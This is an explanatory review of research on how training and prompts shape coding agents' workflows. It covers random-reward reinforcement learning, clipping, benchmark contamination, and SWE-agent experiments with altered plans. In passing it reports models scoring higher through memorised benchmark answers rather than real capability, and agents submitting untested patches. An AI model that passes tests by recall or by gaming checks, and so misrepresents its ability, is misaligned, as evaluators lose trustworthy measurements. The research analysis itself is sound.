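This kind of fine-tuning seems to change what a model does by default more than what it is able to do. Li and colleagues got similar results when they trained only added weights, which made up less than 5% of the total. On one set of problems, the fine-tuned model did about as well in one attempt as the original model did in the best of 2 to 16 attempts. So the original model could already solve many of those problems, but not reliably.

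In these experiments, the model writes every step of its chain of reasoning itself. An agent also has to respond to the output of its commands, and shuffling its trajectory would separate commands from their results. The general finding that a student model learns how one step leads to the next probably carries over to agents. But we can't infer from it how much worse a coding agent would be if it trained only on examples of patching a bug before reproducing it.

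### Reward for passing tests

A student rarely does much better than its teacher. Reinforcement learning removes that limit, because the model learns from its own attempts. To see how this affects a workflow, treat the workflow as a single choice between strategies. The model chooses strategy $i$ with probability $p_i$, and runs that use it pass the tests at a rate $r_i$. The average reward is $\bar r=\sum_i p_i r_i$. The probabilities come from adjustable scores $z_i$, with $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, so that raising one strategy's score takes probability away from the others. *Policy-gradient* methods move each score in the direction that increases the average reward. The size of the push on strategy $i$ is

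$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial z_i} = \sum_j r_j \frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

A strategy gains if it does better than the model's current average. With the success rates from the earlier example, the average is $0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.46$:

| Strategy | Probability | Success rate | Success rate minus average | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce first | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.14 | +0.042 |
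| Patch directly | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.06 | −0.042 |

If training adds these amounts to the scores, the model will reproduce first 31.8% of the time instead of 30%. After many such steps, it will almost always do so if the success rates stay the same. Filtering works in a similar way. Dividing the score change of 0.042 by the average success rate of 0.46 gives 0.09, the increase from 30% to 39% produced by keeping only successful runs.

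The reward depends only on the tests, so training reinforces reproducing the bug only if doing so leads to more passes. If the model succeeded equally often with and without reproducing the bug, training would favour neither strategy. If the model wrote poor reproduction scripts that misled it, training would discourage reproduction, even though the strategy might have helped with more practice.

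The factor $p_i$ means that training strengthens a common strategy faster than a rare one. With the same success rates but a probability of 1%, the push on "reproduce first" would be 0.002, about a twentieth of its size in the table, and at a probability of zero there would be no push. Training also has to estimate success rates from the model's own runs, so a strategy that the model never tries produces no evidence. If the model makes eight attempts at a task, a strategy with a probability of 1% has only an 8% chance of appearing among them, and even then it may fail through bad luck.

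Shen and colleagues also point out that weak models learn slowly or not at all from reinforcement learning because nearly all of their runs fail. Developers therefore usually fine-tune first, so that the model already tries sensible strategies and sometimes succeeds. But Singhal and colleagues observed that very long fine-tuning reduces what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. A plausible reason is that the model has by then settled on its teacher's habits and tries little else.

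A real agent makes dozens of small choices rather than a single choice between strategies, and the reward comes at the end. Training then applies the same reward to every action in the run, including actions that made no difference. If an agent habitually runs a pointless check after a correct fix, training reinforces the check along with the fix.

### Random rewards and Qwen2.5-Math

Under this rule, a reward unrelated to success should have no effect on average. If a coin toss decides the reward, every strategy has the same expected reward, so $r_i = \bar r$ and the push is zero. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless reported that random rewards made a popular language model for mathematics much better at a standard benchmark.

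The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solved 49.4% of MATH-500 at the start. The researchers trained it with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and compares their rewards within the group. They changed only the rule for awarding the reward:

| Reward | An answer earns it if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | It matches the true answer | 29.1 |
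| Majority vote | It matches the most common of 64 earlier answers by the same model | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | It matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | It puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

Versions of Llama (from Meta) and OLMo 2 (from the Allen Institute for AI), by contrast, mostly gained little from the incorrect and random rewards, or got worse. Shao and colleagues looked for what Qwen2.5-Math did differently and found that it often reasoned in code. In 65% of its answers, it wrote a Python program followed by the program's output, which it had to predict because it couldn't run the program. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers in ordinary language. The researchers conjecture that the model had seen many such solutions in pretraining.

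During training, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% within 15 steps for most of the rewards. With random rewards it rose more slowly, eventually reaching 95.6%. Averaged over the different rewards, 58.3% of the gain in correct answers was on problems where the model switched from ordinary language to code.

They then changed the habit directly by making the model begin every answer with a sentence announcing that it would use Python. This raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, but cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they withheld the format reward from any answer with code, that reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math. But the incorrect-label reward worked equally well on MATH-500 with or without this restriction, so code use cannot explain all of the gains.

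Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose sister model, behaved as the policy-gradient rule predicts. It used code in 92.2% of its answers, but was right only 39.9% of the time with code and 61.5% without. The rule therefore gives a small positive push to ordinary language, about $0.078 \times (0.615-0.416) = 0.016$. Rewarding correct answers moved the model away from code. Averaged over the rewards that changed its strategy, 93.9% of the accuracy gain came from answers that switched from code to language. The comparison is only approximate, since a model may choose code for harder problems.

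### How clipping can favour habits

The rule above leaves out *clipping*, which GRPO uses to keep the model from moving too far on old data. The algorithm usually makes several updates on each batch of answers before sampling again, so it tracks the ratio $\rho$ of each token's current probability to its probability when the batch was sampled. With a typical setting, a rewarded answer stops pushing a token's probability up once $\rho$ exceeds 1.2, and an unrewarded answer stops pushing it down once $\rho$ falls below 0.8.

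With random rewards, upward and downward pushes are equally likely and cancel out as long as $\rho$ stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Above that range only the downward pushes remain, and below it only the upward ones. But a token that is already likely may never reach the upper limit, because probabilities cannot exceed 1. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be $1.2 \times 0.85 = 1.02$, so clipping never pushes it down and can only push it back up after a fall. A token at 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024, and clipping pushes it back down if it rises further. On average, this makes the model do more of what it was already likely to do.

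Shao and colleagues tested this by removing the effect of clipping in three ways. Random rewards increased both the use of code and the score with clipping, but produced no consistent improvement over 650 training steps without it, although scores in individual runs rose or fell by chance. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper. In the revised version of February 2026, they propose clipping as the explanation and add that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

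### Remembered answers

Wu and colleagues accept that clipping favours likely tokens, but they argue that these tokens belonged to memorised answers. They think MATH-500 was in Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data, and that reinforcement learning made the model better at retrieving the answers.

To test for memorisation, they gave each model the first 60% of a problem's text and had it continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems word for word and correctly answered 53.6%, without seeing the whole question. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released in 2025, Qwen completed none of the problems exactly and answered 2% correctly. This pattern is hard to explain without contamination.

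They also found that the Qwen base models did much worse on MATH-500 when the question was wrapped in the official chat format, so part of the apparent gain came from adapting to that format. But random rewards still helped after they allowed for this.

Wu and colleagues tested whether random rewards work on problems that a model cannot have memorised, using long arithmetic expressions that a program generated from random numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions and tested it on another 300, separately for five-step and ten-step expressions. The true answers often have many decimal places, so the reward for correctness gave partial credit for close answers. With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and improved the model marginally at most, while rewarding wrong answers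 soon ruined its performance.

The contamination is well established, but the arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence about what caused the gains, because it changed the type of problem as well as ruling out recall. Many competition problems can be solved in several ways, so switching to a better method can help. A long sum needs the same operations whichever method the model uses, so random rewards might fail there because the model has no better habit to switch to.

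Shao and colleagues report evidence both for and against contamination. Qwen2.5-Math kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in benchmark problems, which would have made remembered answers wrong. But it stopped using code when they retold the problems with a different story, which suggests that the habit depended on familiar wording. Random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME, a competition for school students. On the 2025 AIME, which is more recent than the models' training data, rewards based on anything other than the true answer changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

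The experiment with the Python sentence does not distinguish an internalised workflow from contamination. Wu and colleagues noticed that many of Qwen's answers to incomplete problems contained valid Python code, perhaps because its training data included benchmark problems with worked solutions. If so, the model may have picked up its habit of writing code from the same documents in which it saw the solutions, and asking for code could help it recall a solution as well as derive one.

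### Gains on fresh problems

Later work has supported each side. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops the memory explanation by hypothesising that such training switches Qwen2.5 from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that contamination is not essential. They say random rewards harm a strong model less because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, they also consider the bias from clipping too small to provide a learning signal.

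Chen and colleagues add that their training problems appear in none of the sources that Qwen2.5-Math's developers list. This is weak evidence against contamination, because Wu and colleagues found the clearest signs of memorisation in the test problems. The training problems also came partly from the AMC and AIME competitions, and Qwen2.5-Math completed 42% of one set of AMC problems word for word. The published list evidently omits some of what the model has seen.

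The strongest evidence against contamination as the sole cause came in autumn 2026 from *Probe with Participation Trophies*. Mao, Yu and colleagues took checkpoints from different stages of OLMo-2-7B's development and trained them on newly generated school-level arithmetic problems. Rewarding correct answers had little effect on checkpoints from early in pretraining but began to work on later ones, while random rewards remained weak. After mid-training began, introducing a mixture of more specialised data, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy. Because the problems were new, the model could not have been recalling their answers.

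One of their experiments also separates the learner from the answers it learns from. The researchers took a version from the end of pretraining and another from shortly after the start of mid-training. They had each version write a set of answers, assigned random rewards to them once, and trained both versions on each set. Within a set, the two learners received identical answers with identical rewards. Each row of the table summarises 16 runs:

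| Answers written by | Learner | Starting accuracy (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained version | Pretrained version | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Pretrained version | Mid-trained version | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Mid-trained version | Pretrained version | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Mid-trained version | Mid-trained version | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The mid-trained version gained more from either set. The lucky wrong answers were the same for both learners, so the explanation by Chen and colleagues cannot explain why one gained more. Mao and colleagues conclude that the difference lies in what the learner can already do but does not yet do reliably. The best runs with random rewards did much better than the average, so random rewards were not a dependable way to train a model.

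In another test, the researchers replaced the question with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. Training with random rewards then raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy never rose above 23%. The model cannot have learned any arithmetic from these prompts, because they contained no real questions. It may have learned to respond to such an instruction with a chain of steps and a properly formatted answer, which could explain much of the gain.

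Contamination remains a good explanation for much of Qwen's improvement on MATH-500, but not for OLMo's improvement on new problems. Clipping does introduce a bias, and the consistent gains disappeared when Shao and colleagues removed it from their experiments, but researchers disagree about whether the bias is large enough to be the main cause. The claim that training amplifies an existing habit has held up best. It is compatible with either mechanism, and the habit can be a way of working or the recall of a stored answer. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

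All of this evidence comes from mathematics, where an answer is a single piece of text. If random rewards affect coding agents in the same way, a model that reproduces bugs more often after reinforcement learning may not have learned from the tests that reproduction works. Training may instead have amplified a habit it already had. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with spurious rewards as a control. For a coding agent, this would mean training one copy on real test results and another on random rewards, then attributing to the tests only the difference in how often the two copies reproduce bugs.

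## What agents do when the plan is taken away

An agent that repairs software in a sensible order may be following the plan in its prompt. Liu and colleagues tested this by deleting the plan from SWE-agent's prompt and recording what the agent did. They also tried plans with a phase removed, added, moved or repeated. If an agent keeps to an order that its prompt no longer mentions, the order most likely comes from the model's weights, although the tool descriptions may still hint at it.

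The researchers ran the agent with four models. GPT-5 mini is a small reasoning model from OpenAI. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 come from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained R1 to reason at length before answering. Devstral-small is a 24-billion-parameter coding model from the French company Mistral. All four were well behind the strongest models by the time the researchers presented the study in October 2026.

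Each model attempted 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 31 from SWE-bench Pro under eight settings: the standard plan, no plan and six altered plans. This produced 21,120 trajectories. The total suggests that each model attempted each task ten times, three times with the standard plan and once in each of the other settings.

### From commands to phases

To compare so many runs, the researchers needed to recognise the phases automatically, so they used Graphectory, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*. It turns each trajectory into a graph. Each distinct action, meaning a command with its arguments, becomes a node, and arrows show the order in which the agent acted. If the agent repeats an action, the arrow leads back to the existing node, so repetition appears as a loop.

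Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026), in *Graphectory Viewer*, describe the processing. The program first splits up chained commands, because agents often put several on one line. It then gives each action a phase. Some commands have only one use, and for those it looks the phase up in a list. For the others, it checks whether the action involves a test file and whether the agent has already edited the program:

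- Editing an ordinary source file counts as patching.
- Creating or editing a test file counts as localisation before the first patch and as validation after it.
- Reading or searching files counts as localisation, except that reading a test file after a patch counts as validation.
- Running Python or a test suite counts as localisation before the first patch and as validation after it.

Anything else gets the label "general". The 2025 method had three phases and counted reproduction as part of localisation. For the plan study, Liu and colleagues split localisation into navigation and reproduction, and put runs of the project's existing tests in a separate category. Agents also type short Python programs directly into the command line. The researchers' program searches these for signs of a test, such as an assertion or an imported testing library.

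Two runs from the 2025 paper, which both fixed the same Django bug, illustrate the result. Devstral-small found the file `client.py` in four steps, wrote a reproduction script, and spent five steps on edits, two of which repeated a failed edit. It then looked at the file again, made another edit and ran the script. DeepSeek-V3 found the file in six steps, edited it once and submitted. If N is finding or viewing a file, R is writing a reproduction script, P is editing, V is running the script, and subscripts count consecutive steps, the runs are $N_4RP_5NPV$ and $N_6P$.

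Devstral-small wrote its script before editing but apparently did not run it until afterwards, so it never saw the bug happen. The run still contains an R because the labels record the kind of step an agent attempted, whether or not it succeeded.

Two of the researchers checked the program by labelling 320 actions themselves without seeing its labels, and agreement was almost perfect (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.99, where 1 is complete agreement). They took the first example of each of the four phases from 20 runs for each of four models, which gives 320 actions only if every sampled run contained all four phases. So the labels are accurate when the program finds a phase, but the check is weaker evidence about runs where the program found no reproduction, since it might have missed one.

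### Scoring a run against its plan

Let $\Phi$ be the set of phases in the plan, $m$ the number of those phases, and $S$ the set of phases that occur in the run. Liu and colleagues calculate three scores and combine them:

$$\mathrm{PPC} = \frac{|\Phi \cap S|}{|\Phi|}, \qquad \mathrm{POC} = \frac{\mathrm{LIS}(i_1,\dots,i_m)}{m}, \qquad \mathrm{PPF} = \frac{|\Phi|}{|\Phi \cup S|}$$

$$\mathrm{PC} = (\mathrm{PPC}\cdot\mathrm{POC}\cdot\mathrm{PPF})^{1/3}$$

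Plan phase compliance (PPC) is the share of planned phases that occur. Plan order compliance (POC) measures their order using the longest increasing subsequence, which is the largest number of phases whose first occurrences follow the planned order. Plan phase fidelity (PPF) falls if the agent does something outside the plan. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, so a high value on one cannot fully make up for a low value on another.

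In one of the paper's examples, the agent wrote and revised a reproduction script (R) in steps 1 to 4, read the code (N) in steps 5 to 7, tried its first edit (P) in step 8 and began validating (V) in step 10. All four phases occur, so PPC is 1. In the planned order of N, R, P and V, the phases first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence (1, 8 and 10) contains three of the four steps, so POC is 0.75. Nothing falls outside the plan, so PPF is 1, and the overall score is $0.75^{1/3}$, or 0.91.

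In another example, the agent read files for three steps, made an edit and submitted. Only two of the four phases occurred, so PPC is 0.5. They were in the right order, but the formula divides by four, so POC is also 0.5. With a PPF of 1, the overall score is $0.25^{1/3}$, or 0.63. Neither of these runs fixed its bug, but DeepSeek-V3's successful repair in `client.py` would also score 0.63.

The same formulas give these scores for other simple runs under the standard plan:

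| What the agent does | PPC | POC | PPF | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four phases in order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, and also runs existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| Reproduces before navigating | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Skips reproduction | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Runs existing tests instead of writing new ones to validate | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.77 |
| Only navigates and patches | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |

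A skipped phase lowers both PPC and POC, so a low POC does not necessarily mean that the agent worked in the wrong order. When the plan left out reproduction, for example, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.67 on both measures for the tasks it solved. POC cannot exceed PPC in any run, so the equal averages mean that the agent followed the planned order almost every time in the phases it did carry out.

The scores also penalise some good practice. An agent loses marks for triggering the bug before reading the code, although people often work in that order. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often ran existing tests without being told to, which lowered their fidelity scores even though it is a sensible way to check that a patch has broken nothing else. Liu and colleagues accept that this habit is useful and conclude that the standard plan is incomplete.

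### How closely agents follow the standard plan

With the standard plan in the prompt, Devstral-small consistently went through all four phases in order. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easier problems and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan (its PPF was 0.99), but it frequently left phases out or reproduced the bug before navigating. DeepSeek-R1 complied least.

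Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 had significantly higher compliance on the tasks they solved than on those they failed. DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear difference ($p=0.60$), and GPT-5 mini's compliance was slightly higher on its failures, though this could easily be chance ($p=0.285$). Such comparisons can mislead. GPT-5 mini, for example, reproduced the bug mainly on the hard tasks, which it also failed more often.

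A fairer comparison is between successful and failed attempts at the same task. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) made this comparison in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, using 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents, which covered 14 models and eight scaffolds. Agents that gathered context before editing and put more effort into validation succeeded more often. This supports the general idea behind the standard plan across a much wider range of models. But the successes and failures come from different agents, and a stronger model may both validate more and write better patches. Taking the plan away from a single model avoids that problem.

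### Repairs without a plan

With the plan removed, SWE-agent's prompt contained only an instruction to make changes that would meet the requirements in the issue. Devstral-small still started by navigating, and most of its runs followed NRPV with some other steps in between. GPT-5 mini kept part of the sequence but often dropped reproduction, as it had when given the plan. The two DeepSeek models mostly fell back to NP, where they found a file, edited it and submitted.

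These defaults fit what we know about training, at least for Devstral-small. According to the 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, Mistral trained an earlier version of the model in OpenHands, another scaffold. The OpenHands prompt includes instructions to find the relevant files, write a script that reproduces the problem, then edit the code and test the changes. If Devstral-small learned its steps by imitating runs with this prompt, its internalised workflow came from the written plan in the prompt.

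All four models solved fewer tasks without the plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, whose habits already resembled the plan, and much larger for the DeepSeek models, especially R1. Most of the tasks that agents solved only with the plan were of medium difficulty (15 minutes to an hour for a human engineer).

The models that followed the plan least lost the most without it. Liu and colleagues suggest that even a partly followed plan keeps the agent's reasoning directed at its goal, and that without one the DeepSeek models settle on an answer too soon. Their runs did become shorter and simpler. The plan may also have helped by getting these models to test their patches in some runs, when they would otherwise have tested almost none.

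### Plans with a missing phase

The altered plans affected the models differently. The table leaves out DeepSeek-R1, which had technical problems in several settings.

| Plan in the prompt | Devstral-small | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Small drop in success | Small drop | Substantial drop |
| N, P, V | Notable drop | Notable drop | Drop |
| N, R, P | Smaller drop than with N, P, V | Large drop | Slight drop |
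| Existing tests, N, R, P, V, existing tests | Minimal drop | Minimal drop | Larger drop |
| N, R, P, V, then a summary of the changes | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| N, P, R, V | Moderate drop | Moderate drop | Five more tasks solved |
| N, R, P, V, repeated every five steps | Improvement | Improvement | Improvement |

Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. The best evidence comes from Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which both performed worse and reproduced bugs less consistently when the plan left out reproduction than when they had no plan. When the prompt lists only three steps, the agent seems to treat the list as complete and is more likely to skip the fourth, which it tends to take by habit when it has no plan.

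GPT-5 mini did especially badly when the plan left out validation. It normally relies on failing tests to detect a wrong patch, and without them it submitted too early. DeepSeek-V3's performance, by contrast, fell only slightly when the plan left out validation, but fell a lot when there was no plan.

Agents sometimes carried out a phase that had been left out of the plan. The fidelity scores give a rough estimate of how often this happened. Suppose DeepSeek-V3 is working from the plan N, R, P and the only phase it ever adds is validation. Each run then has a PPF of 0.75 if it includes validation and 1 if it doesn't. The average PPF on solved tasks was 0.87, so about half of those runs would have included validation. The estimate is rough partly because the published figures contain a mistake. They give DeepSeek-V3 a POC of 0.77 and a PPC of 0.72 for the same runs, but POC can't exceed PPC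 under the formulas.

We can learn little about plans from DeepSeek-R1's results because the model often failed to format its commands correctly. When the plan left out reproduction, the model wrote its commands as plain text in 349 runs (about 70%) instead of using the format the scaffold requires. The scaffold rejected the commands and eventually ended the run. The same thing happened in 413 runs when the only change to the plan was a request for an extra summary at the end, which gives an agent no reason to find or fix a bug differently.

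With validation missing from the plan, R1's average PPC on unsolved tasks was 0.20. That plan has three phases, so the average run completed less than one of them, and many runs must have ended before any real work on the bug. Liu and colleagues suggest that the altered plans destabilise how R1 interacts with the scaffold, and they suspect that R1's training rewarded short-term results too much. Whatever the cause, the low scores mostly reflect rejected commands. The 2025 paper had already noted such early terminations in R1's ordinary runs, so they may also explain some of its large drop with no plan.

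### Extra steps, a new order and reminders

One altered plan told the agent to run the project's existing tests at the start and end, which is good practice. This made almost no difference to Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which already ran those tests, but DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer tasks. It received long test output before it had looked at any code, and the researchers think this led it to focus on setting up the test environment instead of finding the bug. A step that helps one agent can therefore distract another that has not learned to use the results.

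The reordered plan put patching the code before writing the reproduction test. Devstral-small mostly kept reproducing bugs before patching them. Its average POC on solved tasks was 0.75, the same score the old order, NRPV, gets against the new plan, NPRV. DeepSeek-V3, which rarely reproduced bugs anyway, often went straight from navigation to patching as instructed.

However, the scores are a poor measure of how closely agents follow this plan, because the researchers count any new test that an agent writes after an edit as validation. An agent that followed the reordered plan perfectly would therefore have no reproduction step (R) in its record and would lose marks for skipping it.

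DeepSeek-V3 solved 196 tasks with the reordered plan and 191 with the standard one, a gain of one percentage point, which is far too small to mean anything from single runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of several agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified without changing anything, and the gap between an agent's best and worst runs was between 2.2 and 6.0 points. Results still varied when the models always chose the most probable token. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that it would take about 36 runs to reliably detect a one-point gain. When Liu and colleagues looked only at tasks with stable results, DeepSeek-V3 did 0.3 points worse with the reordered plan.

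Repeating the standard plan every five steps improved success for all four models. The researchers reasoned that a long history of file contents and error messages weakens the influence of the original instructions, and they saw fewer detours into irrelevant directories when they repeated the plan. Compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the others. Fewer detours need not raise compliance, because POC depends only on the first time each phase occurs. An agent that completes all four phases and then spends 40 steps on irrelevant work does not get a lower score for order.

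The 2025 paper tested a stronger intervention, in which a program monitored the agent and sent it a warning when it broke the plan or seemed stuck. The program could also block the agent from submitting a patch it hadn't validated. On 86 tasks where agents had repeatedly run into trouble, this raised the resolution rate by an average of 11.9%. The warnings also told the agent what it was doing wrong, so the plan itself may account for only part of the improvement.

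Prompts may matter less for today's stronger models than for these four. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the scaffold's prompt affects how agents work, but less so as the model improves.

### Tasks solved only without the plan

Surprisingly, each model also solved some tasks without the plan that it had failed with the standard plan. Liu and colleagues suggest that contamination may be the reason. Perhaps the model had memorised the fix, but the plan made it write a reproduction test first, and trying to pass a bad test led it away from that fix.

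Many of these successes were probably luck. The researchers ran the standard plan three times and kept only the tasks on which a model succeeded every time or failed every time. Far fewer tasks then remained that it could solve only without the plan:

| Model | Solved only without the plan | Still so on stable tasks | Tasks with mixed results over three standard runs | Number expected by chance |
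|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 4 | 96 | 32 |
| Devstral-small | 28 | 16 | 189 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 4 | 174 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 7 | 210 | 70 |

The last column is an estimate of how many such tasks there would be if the plan made no difference. Suppose a model solves a task with probability $p$ in every run. The chance of a mixed result over three runs is

$$1-p^3-(1-p)^3 = 3p(1-p)$$

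The chance of failing in one particular run and succeeding in another is $p(1-p)$, exactly a third of that. So dividing the number of mixed tasks by three gives the number we would expect an agent to fail with the plan and solve without it by chance. For GPT-5 mini, the expected number was 32 and the actual number was 34. The other models had fewer than expected.

Lower overall success without the plan would explain a shortfall for the DeepSeek models, but not such a large one for Devstral-small, whose success hardly changed. Devstral-small's three standard runs may have differed by more than chance. Liu and colleagues found statistically significant differences between repeated runs with McNemar's test, which they interpret as confirmation that the agents are random. But this test checks whether one run solved more tasks overall than chance would allow, and runs of an unchanged agent should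 seldom differ in that way. Something else may have varied between runs, such as the service that ran the model, and could also have affected the comparison with the no-plan setting.

The 4, 7, 16 and 4 tasks that remained are better candidates for a real effect, but luck could still explain some of them. A model that solves a task one time in five has about a 10% chance of failing three times in a row and then succeeding on the fourth attempt, so forty such tasks would produce about four apparent cases. Bjarnason and colleagues found many tasks that agents solve only some of the time. One of their agents solved 52.9% of the benchmark at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times.

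Liu and colleagues read the trajectories for these remaining tasks and found the same pattern in all four models. With the plan, the agent wrote an incorrect reproduction test, then repeatedly patched the code and failed the test. Without the plan, it skipped reproduction and wrote a correct patch.

This pattern can occur without any memory of the fix. Suppose an agent working on pocketclock writes a test that expects "1 hour 0 minutes" for 3,600 seconds. It then correctly changes `>` to `>=`, and the display now reads "1 hour". The test still fails, so the agent concludes that its patch was wrong and then breaks the function. Without the test, it would have submitted the right answer. Skipping reproduction would therefore help both a model that had memorised the 2019 fix and one that had just noticed the faulty comparison.

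Giving the agent a correct reproduction test would show how much of the harm comes from bad tests. If the agent then solved these tasks even when following the plan, the plan's only fault would be asking for a test the model can't write. Finding out how the model knew the fix would still require evidence about the particular tasks.

Devstral-small probably kept testing its patches even when the plan left out validation. The researchers see its fairly good results with that plan as another sign of contamination, since it seemed able to write correct patches without testing them. The evidence for continued testing is its PPF, which was about 0.8 with plans that included all four phases. That corresponds to one kind of extra step, most likely running the existing tests. With the plan N, R, P, one kind of extra step would give 0.75 and two kinds 0.6. Devstral-small averaged 0.63 on solved tasks,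 so most of those runs contained a second kind, presumably the omitted validation. The researchers also found that agents had kept validating in the tasks they solved only with this plan.

### The check on SWE-bench Pro

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Pro, where licences make it less likely that developers trained on the code. They reasoned that if a model's workflow depends on having seen SWE-bench Verified, its compliance should fall on less familiar tasks. On average it fell by 13%. The agents gave up on reproduction tests earlier and often validated with existing tests instead of writing new ones. The DeepSeek models spent most of their effort alternating between navigation and patching, and never reached validation.

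SWE-bench Pro is also much harder, which could produce the same behaviour. Its reference fixes are much longer, so an agent has more to find and change before it has anything worth testing. Some of the drop may also come from the scoring. An agent that validates with existing tests rather than new ones scores 0.77 instead of 1 (see the earlier table), though using existing tests may be the better choice in a large project with good ones.

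Contamination could raise or lower compliance. A model trained on successful runs from SWE-bench Verified might well follow the standard steps more faithfully there, as the researchers suppose. But a model that remembers the fixes could go straight to the right file, edit it and submit, and would then comply less on SWE-bench Verified than on unfamiliar tasks. If the drop in compliance on SWE-bench Pro is evidence about contamination at all, it is evidence against remembered fixes being the main influence on the agents' behaviour.

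The sample was also small and unusual. The models failed nearly all of the original 266 Python tasks, so the researchers kept only the 31 that at least one model had solved with the standard plan. These are likely to be the easiest tasks, and perhaps the most familiar. The choice also favours the standard plan in any comparison of success rates, because an agent solved some of the 31 with that plan by luck and would probably solve fewer on a second attempt, whatever the prompt contained.

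Stronger models would allow a better test. *Trajectory shapes* (2026), an analysis of agent runs on nilenso's company blog, reports that SWE-agent solved 43.7% of 730 SWE-bench Pro tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 36.3% with GPT-5. With models like these, researchers could compare plans on hundreds of tasks without first selecting those an agent had already solved. They could also compare compliance on tasks of similar difficulty from the two benchmarks, which would rule out difficulty, the most obvious alternative explanation for the 13% drop.

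## How default habits differ between models and how far prompts change them

The four models in the plan study reacted differently to the same prompts, partly because they started from different habits. To compare the habits themselves, it helps to keep the prompt fixed and change only the model. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, did this with six models from late 2025. (The lead author is Zhi Chen, whose group is not the one that studied random rewards.)

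### Six models, one scaffold

The researchers collected published runs of each model on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. All of the runs used mini-swe-agent, which gives the model only a command line. Its prompt includes the advice "Test edge cases to ensure your fix is robust", but the model decides whether to write a test file, when to write it and what to put in it. The researchers counted a file as a test if it was a Python file whose name began with "test" or ended in `_test.py` or `tests.py`. All figures in the table are percentages:

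| Model | Tasks solved | Runs with a new test file | Same, on solved tasks | Same, on unsolved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | 62.0 | 63.6 | 57.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 97.9 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0 | 88.4 | 92.3 | 82.5 |

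GPT-5.2 hardly ever wrote a test file, yet it solved nearly as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote test files in five out of every six runs. MiniMax M2 wrote them in almost every run and solved fewer tasks than either.

The tasks, scaffold and prompt were the same for every model, so they can't explain why the rates ranged from 2.4% to 98.6%. Whether a model solved the task doesn't explain it either, since no model's rate differed by more than 10 points between solved and unsolved tasks. The difference therefore seems to come from the models themselves, presumably because their developers trained them on different runs and rewards. All six models received the same hint about testing, so the rates show how they respond to that hint rather than what they do unprompted.

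Older agents also behaved consistently from task to task. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately whether the fix was simple or complex, while Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands waited until about the tenth step. The stronger agents spent 35–37% of their steps on validation at every level of complexity, while the weaker ones spent 12–19%.

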